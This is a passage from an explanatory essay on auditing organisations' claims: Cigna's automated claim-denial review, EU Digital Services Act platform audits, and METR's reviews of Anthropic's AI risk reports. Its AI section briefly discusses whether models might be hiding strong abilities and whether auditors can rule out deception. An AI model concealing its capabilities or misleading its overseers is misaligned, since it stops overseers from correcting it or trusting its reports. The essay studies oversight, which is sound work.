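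The order also shows how much can depend on a company's own records. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their legal claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs believed that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The judge therefore treated it as undisputed that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. An auditor would treat Cigna's files as corroboration of this, but not as verification.

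Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and let the claims about Cigna's review process continue for the other three plaintiffs. By 24 August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. Two plaintiffs remained. The parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to seek class-action status, which would let them represent other patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The documents and testimony may show what the directors saw on their screens, but no court has yet decided that question.

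### Why a simple matching system is a useful case

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary. PxDx doesn't learn from data, but it meets the Dutch auditors' definition of an algorithm, which is a set of rules that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question. The label makes little difference to an audit of the doctors. With either a list of codes or a neural network, the log will contain the same signature whether the reviewer read the file or only clicked "submit".

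Anyone with the codes on a bill and Cigna's published policy can check whether they match. A neural network has no such list of codes, so its reviewers have less to check a recommendation against and may be more tempted to accept it.

### Testing whether the review is real

An auditor can start with the time reviewers spend on each case. Suppose experienced doctors need four minutes to read a patient's file. If the log shows that a director approved each denial within two seconds of opening the file, the director did not read the files. Long times are weaker evidence of review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so the auditor also needs a record of which documents the reviewer opened. The auditor needs the time for every case, because an average can hide very short reviews. If a reviewer spends one second on each of 95 cases and ten minutes on each of another five,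 the average is 31 seconds.

A short review may also be enough if little remains to be decided. Cigna argues that its directors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on medical research. But if a policy settled the question in advance, a truthful explanation would tell the patient that the decision came from the policy and that a doctor signed it.

The share of recommendations that reviewers overturn is hard to interpret. Suppose the software is wrong in two cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer overturns those two, but a careless one who overturns two at random has the same rate and will probably miss both errors. If reviewers overturn nothing, they may be approving cases without checking them, or the software may have made no mistakes. An organisation can also raise the rate by telling staff to reverse a few minor cases. The auditor should therefore sample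 both upheld and overturned cases and ask independent experts to decide them without seeing the recommendation.

Reversals on appeal are a separate measure, and they cover only the people who appeal. In May 2023 a congressional committee asked Cigna how many PxDx claims each director had denied and how often appeals succeeded. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair cited figures from a different Cigna process, advance approval of treatment under its Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled people. Patients appealed about one in five of those denials, and about 80% of the appeals succeeded. Cigna therefore reversed about 16% of all denials, and nobody re-examined the four in five that patients didn't appeal. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if all of them had won, that would not show how many of the other denials were wrong.

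An auditor can test the reviewers directly by adding cases with a recommendation known to be wrong and counting how many they catch. For PxDx, the auditor could plant a claim that has the wrong diagnosis code but whose patient file clearly documents a condition that justifies the medical test. A director would have to open the file to catch the error, so the results would show whether Cigna's directors read the files or only the codes.

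Careful people miss errors too, so the auditor should give the same cases to similar reviewers who don't see the software's recommendation. If these reviewers decide 55 of 60 cases correctly and the organisation's own reviewers only 15, the recommendation or the pace of work is probably keeping the organisation's reviewers from using their own judgement. A good score can mislead if the errors are too obvious or if staff know about the test. Staff may find out because somebody in the organisation usually has to help add the cases and stop any real letters or payments that would result. The auditor can compare the logs from before and during the test, because a sudden rise in time per case suggests that staff found out.

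### The power to say no

A reviewer may spot an error and still be unable to act on it. A job description can support an insurer's statement that its medical directors may approve any claim, and past reversals can verify that some of them have used that power. Neither shows what would happen to a director who regularly refused to sign denials. An auditor faces the same uncertainty about an executive at an AI company who has the formal power to stop a model's release but has never used it.

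An auditor can use workload to refute a claim of practical authority. At four minutes per file, reading 121,000 claim files would take about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, but the director dealt with them in two months. The director had time to use any authority held on paper for only a small fraction of the claims.

An auditor will find it harder to check whether reviewers were free to disagree. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and an auditor could compare this with their contracts and bonus rules. But Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, and no contract would show how a manager reacted to a low number. Current staff may be afraid to tell an auditor, while former staff may hold a grudge or, like the doctors who spoke to ProPublica, insist on anonymity. Without such testimony, the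 auditor has to rely on the company's word.

The ICO's guidance recommends that the people who review a decision include someone who implemented it. That person knows the case but also has a reason to defend the result.

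## Impact explanations: platform risk assessments under the EU Digital Services Act

Impact is the hardest type of explanation to check because an organisation can't log what would have happened to people if it had never used the system. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to report every year on how their services may harm people and society and what they have done about it. The platforms must also pay outside auditors to check these reports.

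### The missing comparison

Suppose a video platform starts showing teenagers a warning before videos about extreme dieting. Teenagers' views of these videos fall from 10 million in January to 8 million in February, and the platform reports that the warning cut views by 20%. An auditor with access to the platform's records can check both totals. But teenagers may watch more of these videos in January because of New Year's resolutions, so views might have fallen without the warning.

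The platform could measure the warning's effect by withholding it from a random sample of teenagers. If views in that sample fell by 15%, the total without the warning would have been about 8.5 million, so the warning reduced it by only about 6%. An outsider can't run this experiment because the platform decides who sees the warning. Kaplan and colleagues created their own comparison for TikTok's "Not Interested" button by cloning automated accounts, but automated accounts can't be used to measure a warning's effect on eating disorders.

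Even the platform may have nothing to compare against when it assesses effects on a whole society. A country holds each election only once. If a platform withholds a feature from some voters, they still talk to voters who have it, so the platform can't learn from the experiment how the election would have gone without the feature.

Impact explanations also contain predictions, which may prove wrong once a system is in use, as Amsterdam found when the bias in Smart Check changed direction during its pilot. A prediction that a risk is low is hard to refute, because a serious incident can happen even when its probability is low.

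An outsider can check some claims about harm without a comparison. If an online marketplace says that few of its phone chargers are unsafe, an outsider can buy a hundred and test them. The tests show how common the harm is, but not how much of it the marketplace causes, for example by recommending unsafe chargers to people who would otherwise have bought safe ones.

### From risk assessment to published audit

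The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), Article 34 requires the companies that run them to assess any systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including their algorithms. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce these risks.

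Under Article 37, each company pays an independent auditor to assess its compliance at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company reports what it has done about them. Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its own follow-up report, but lets it remove sensitive information.

Outsiders can't always see a platform's risk assessment. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, received X's first assessment in September 2023. It later refused to consider whether it could release the document, and the European Ombudsman found this refusal to be maladministration, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*.

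The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits and requires "a reasonable level of assurance". In auditing, this means high but not absolute confidence, which the auditor reaches by gathering enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level.

Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accounting standards define what counts as revenue or debt. The DSA has no such definitions for impact. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out that the Act leaves open how companies should assess risks and which indicators can credibly show an infringement of rights. An auditor therefore has no agreed measure of how much harm a warning must prevent to be "effective".

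Assurance also covers only what the auditor examined. In the audit published by X (2025), the audit firm BDO evaluated the "systems and processes" that X had set up to comply with the Act. The audit therefore gives no assurance about X's effect on public debate.

### What the auditors tested

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses two audit reports as its main examples, including EY's report on YouTube (Google, *Independent Audit on YouTube*, 2024). To check the risk assessment, EY inspected YouTube's scoring criteria, its thresholds, and its reasons for the probability and severity it assigned to each risk. Holznagel saw no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or made its own estimate of the risks.

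From this work, EY could verify that YouTube had made an assessment and stated its method. YouTube's files could corroborate that its staff had followed the method. But EY's inspection did not establish whether YouTube had scored the risks accurately.

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees. EY inspected YouTube's code and model documentation and found that the main parameters matched those listed in Google's public Transparency Center. This inspection gives better evidence than a policy document would, because Google is unlikely to have rewritten a working recommender for an audit. If EY saw the code YouTube runs, it verified that the system uses the parameters Google lists.

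A correct list of parameters can still omit how much each one counts. If a platform names watch history and likes, users can't tell whether one matters a hundred times more than the other. An auditor with model access could measure the difference by changing one parameter at a time, but in the same report EY declined to give any form of assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn.

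KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers all 23 audits published in the second round, in late 2025. The table gives the share of audits that reached each opinion on five of the duties.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks, such as recommender systems (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
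| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Take effective measures against the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| State the main parameters of recommender systems (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Auditors gave far more positive opinions on keeping documents, which is easy to check, than on assessing or reducing risks. KPMG notes that many platforms still disclose too little about how their recommender systems weight parameters.

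FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but didn't produce that assessment.

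FTI also criticised how X assessed its policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up may also increase it. Measuring the net effect would require comparing X with a version that removes the posts. FTI didn't need that comparison to reach a negative opinion because it only had to show that X had not considered both effects.

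### Why auditors decline to conclude

According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), many auditors in the latest round of audits gave no opinion on duties that regulators were already investigating. KPMG did not judge TikTok's measures to protect minors, its compliance with transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the online marketplace Shein, including how Shein explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. Deloitte said that details of the investigation are confidential to the Commission, so it had "not been able to obtain all relevant information".

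The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this approach in many cases because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. He also notes that EY gave no opinion on Facebook's risk assessment, even though EY said Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. FTI, by contrast, gave its opinions on X while the Commission was investigating the same duties.

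The auditors' concern is reasonable, because readers could take a positive opinion as proof of compliance while a regulator holds evidence to the contrary. But an auditor could avoid this by publishing the result of each test and withholding only the opinion on compliance. Without those results, outsiders learn less about the platforms that most concern regulators than about other platforms. KPMG, for example, gave no opinion on TikTok's risk assessment in 2024. The European Commission has since preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender system breaches the Act through a "rabbit hole" effect, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

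A company can also take advantage of differences between auditors. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might reach different conclusions. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Critics also say that auditors let platforms set their own standards. Under Meta's contract with EY, EY gives no opinions on how to interpret the law, and its report leaves Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year. An auditor who accepts this definition checks whether Facebook follows its own rule. Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the Act themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, because Article 37 asks them to assess compliance with the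 law.

KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, attributes the many qualified opinions to the broad and subjective interpretation of Articles 34 and 35, and says companies and auditors need more guidance. The delegated regulation also requires auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts", which gives them some justification for not testing. Holznagel thinks published research and whistleblowers' accounts already give ample reason to doubt recommender systems.

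### Stripchat's positive audit

Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only platform to receive a fully positive audit in the 2025 round. In March 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Stripchat and three other sites, Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos, had breached the DSA.

The auditor's positive opinion covered Stripchat's duties to assess risks and protect minors. But the Commission found that Stripchat had not assessed the risks to minors diligently or with objective and thorough methods, according to LaPresse's *Pornhub e siti per adulti, la Ue* (2026). The four sites' assessments gave too much weight to business concerns such as reputational damage. Hernández's *Brussels accuses several porn sites of insufficient underage protective measures* (2026) reports that Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos had also "misrepresented or failed to consider" what they learned from children's rights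 groups. All four sites let in anyone who clicked to confirm that they were over 18.

The findings are preliminary, Stripchat can contest them, and they may concern an earlier assessment than the one its auditor examined. If they stand, the missing comparison doesn't excuse the auditor, because an auditor could have read the assessment for signs of a business focus, asked the children's rights groups what they had told Stripchat, and tried the one-click age check.

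FTI, by contrast, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026. The Commission describes the two sites' age checks in the same terms, so the difference between the audits probably reflects the auditors' standards more than the sites' conduct. Pornhub refuses to verify every visitor's age, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument, which is a claim about impact that an auditor could test by comparing countries before and after they introduced such checks.

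### Buying the products

The Commission's clearest success has been in checking claims about how common a harm is. In May 2026 it fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for its 2024 risk assessment, which relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu. An independent organisation had bought products from the site for the Commission. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a "very high percentage" of the chargers it tested failed basic safety standards, and that many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and product safety authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance.

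Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems. By December 2025, it had not published an audit that could have caught the problem earlier, and it may not have had one.

The test purchases verified that those products were unsafe. Together with the official data, they are strong evidence that Temu underestimated the risk. They don't give the share of unsafe products across the site, since the testers chose which kinds of product to buy. They also don't show how many of the sales resulted from Temu's recommendations. The Commission faulted Temu for not properly examining that question, but didn't have to answer it itself.

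The Commission accepted an action plan in October 2026 under which Temu will examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its countermeasures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). A fall in the number of illegal listings won't be enough to show that the countermeasures work, because sellers may have become better at hiding illegal goods. Temu could instead apply a new check to a random half of its sellers, then have testers buy from both halves without knowing which sellers were checked. If an outside body drew the sample and bought the products, the result would depend much less on trusting Temu.

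In July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. Retail Insight Network reports that AliExpress overstated how well it detected and removed these products because it ignored how few moderators it had for the volume of content they had to review. An auditor can check such a claim by comparing the two numbers, the same arithmetic that exposed the workload of Cigna's doctors. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

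KPMG gave no opinion on AliExpress's risk assessment in 2024. FTI, AliExpress's auditor in 2026, concluded that the company "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective". FTI did not have to prove that the measures had failed, because it put the burden of proof on the company. This approach lets an auditor reach a conclusion without comparing outcomes with and without the measures, which would require an experiment that only the company can run.

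Readers can't easily compare one year's assessment with the next. Scott and Jahangir found that Meta, TikTok, Bing, Shein and others had changed how they score or rank risks in 2026. If a risk falls from "high" to "medium" under a new scale, the platform may have become safer, or the company may only have moved the threshold. An auditor could ask the company to score both years by the old method.

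### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 of the DSA could give outsiders some of the evidence they lack. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can apply for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and platforms must also let qualified researchers use public data. A researcher can use public data to count how often harmful posts appear, but would need internal data to learn whether the recommender made people see more of them. Ideally, this data would include the results of experiments in which the platform changed the recommender for only some users.

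The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only on 29 October 2025. KPMG found that no requests had been made in the period covered by the 2025 audits, so auditors could check only whether platforms had prepared procedures for them. About half of the platforms' audits marked these duties as not applicable.

Even access to public data has been contentious. Auditors reached no conclusion in a quarter of the 2025 audits that covered the duty to provide it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over access for researchers, according to Tech Policy Press. TikTok has faced preliminary findings on the same subject since October 2025, according to Pubaffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

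*How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026) examines recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and concludes that outsiders still know too little about what happens on platforms to judge whether the platforms' safeguards are sufficient. In Romania, the intelligence services uncovered an influence campaign of more than 25,000 TikTok accounts. Such a count can refute a claim that there was no campaign, but it doesn't show how many votes the campaign changed.

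The same duties will soon apply to a chatbot. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess, among other things, how ChatGPT affects users' mental well-being.

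## Safety explanations: AI companies' risk reports and their outside reviewers

Companies that build leading AI models often publish a *system card* with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which contain long arguments about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. American law doesn't require companies to pay an outsider to check these safety explanations, unlike the DSA, which requires platforms in Europe to pay for outside checks. Anthropic has invited checks anyway, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has reviewed its claims several times since October 2025.

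### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's second risk report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers February to July in 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents part of its case as numbered claims, with smaller claims supporting larger ones. In the misalignment section, Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models and the results of an alignment assessment to support the claim that a severe and pervasive fault is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

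A risk report mixes test results, descriptions of safeguards and judgments of overall risk. Test results are the easiest to check, because an outsider with query access can repeat a test once the model is on sale, if the company has described the test well enough. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards can give scant detail about how a company reached its results. A correct result may also mean little outside the test setting, and a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Benzinga (2026) reported that this had begun to happen to Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability, making the company less confident in its conclusions.

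A company's description of a safeguard is a claim about what happens every day, and it can be wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. It retroactively raised its rating of that risk, as ai.rud.is describes.

The reports give overall risk as a short rating. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and kept automated research at "low". An auditor can check the tests and safeguards behind such a rating, but no test measures overall risk directly, and two careful people can weigh the same evidence differently. Reviewers may also lack some of the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

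### A weak argument for a sound conclusion

METR's main reviews concern the danger that AI will automate research and development (R&D), including AI development itself. A model that did much of its developer's research could help build a stronger successor, which would do even more of the research, and each round would leave people less time to check whether the new model was safe.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge such matters badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing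 answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument dealt with full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. This evidence is better than the survey because Anthropic didn't control it, although the lack of public reports doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

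The February report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question was how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's safety policy had set a threshold for this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal before it reaches that threshold.

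The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

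The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader who knew about the threshold would have thought Anthropic was safely below it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could verify that the public version sounded more certain than the private one just by reading both, without measuring the speed of anyone's research.

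METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning before the point of catastrophe.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR based that review on a longer investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. The data covered the stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's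 forecasts for future ones.

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, Brinsa notes. It therefore had records access to the models that mattered most, but not query access. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

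The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

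Such a ratio is sensitive to the pace of progress in the earlier period. To use invented numbers, if the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 a year since, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 13 points a year, recent progress is only about 1.5 times normal. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate might be too high. The confidence interval doesn't cover this possibility, because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score.

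Other reasonable choices of method gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The result also depends on the unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The data against this argument come from models that outsiders can't test.

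Most of the METR staff on the project concluded, from the index and other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR is less certain about work that requires first deciding what is worth doing.

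### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls that figure very uncertain. Like a platform's claim about the effect of a warning, the figure depends on a comparison with something that didn't happen, here a year of research at Anthropic without AI. METR was confident that the computing power used to train models had not grown fast enough to explain the change, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

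Staff accounts varied. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered with a quick emoji, and because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run or find nothing useful in the results.

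The 80% figure is needed to compare METR's main estimate with the threshold, because that estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas Benzinga describes Anthropic's August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying its speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the true pace is three times the old one, the same calculation gives about 2.1. METR's evidence is therefore compatible with a speedup above or below the threshold.

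Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless thought, from reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 5 November that the company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against that policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

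### Which claims METR confirmed

Much of what METR learned came from Anthropic's own records and staff, so few of the company's claims reached the top grade.

| Claim | What METR had to go on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark scores of the unreleased models | Anthropic's records and interviews | Corroborated |
| Training compute did not grow faster than before | Anthropic's data on computing power | Corroborated |
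| Staff work about 12 times as fast with the best internal model | Informal polls | Asserted |
| How Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | Asserted |
| The catastrophic risk from the July models was low | The private risk report and other internal data | A judgment that METR shares |

METR might have verified the benchmark scores by running the tests itself, but that would not have shown whether it had a complete list of models. A company that wanted to appear slower could leave out its best model, though METR reported no sign of this. As in the copyright suit against Anthropic, records that the company kept for its own use are also better evidence than a summary written for outsiders.

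The least certain findings concern the future. METR saw no bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

### When the evidence is withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

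McCandlish defended the decision in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

That argument has some merit, because evidence about acceleration can be useful to a rival, though evidence about a model's misbehaviour is usually less useful. But deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

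METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have mistaken the public evidence for all the evidence. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and METR says they must do so "much more than would be ideal".

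Anthropic's interests don't show which way the evidence was likely to lean. METR contradicted the company's public wording, which suggests that it didn't simply write what Anthropic wanted. But the assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. METR's interests are no clearer, since it has raised money partly to track this kind of acceleration.

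METR's finding of at least some acceleration doesn't depend on one disputed choice, because every version of the analysis it reported found some. Readers have less reason to rely on the figure of two, which depends on how METR weighed evidence they can't see, and even less to rely on the 80%, which depends more heavily on that weighing. If Anthropic releases the models behind the estimate, outsiders will be able to verify their scores on the public benchmarks, but probably too late to influence how Anthropic used the models internally.

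A second reviewer with the same access would help sooner, because readers could see whether both reviewers drew the same conclusion from the same records. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies publish redacted audit reports but give the full text to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would still not see the evidence, but someone with authority over the company could question it.

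### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how strong an audit is, not how safe the audited company is.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; the conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all developers of leading models |
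| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not the company's honesty, because the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

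Current practice went no higher than the lowest level because most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that gave deeper access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

METR went further than that in some ways in its autumn assessment. It examined how a whole company works and used a lot of non-public data, both features of AAL-2. But it still relied on the company's figures for models it never ran, and Anthropic removed one of the planned checks.

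Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and pilot projects. Attempts to prove what data went into a model show why AAL-4 is difficult. To rule out deception, an auditor needs to compare the company's records with something the company can't alter, and cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow for large models. The auditor would also have to be sure that the company had no undisclosed model or data centre, and examining the disclosed ones can't establish that.

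### Who pays and who publishes

METR relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models and access to unreleased ones, which METR has disclosed can "incentivize a cordial relationship". According to NPR, METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

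During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Such rules would exclude some of the few qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

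Consulting firms have other conflicts of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

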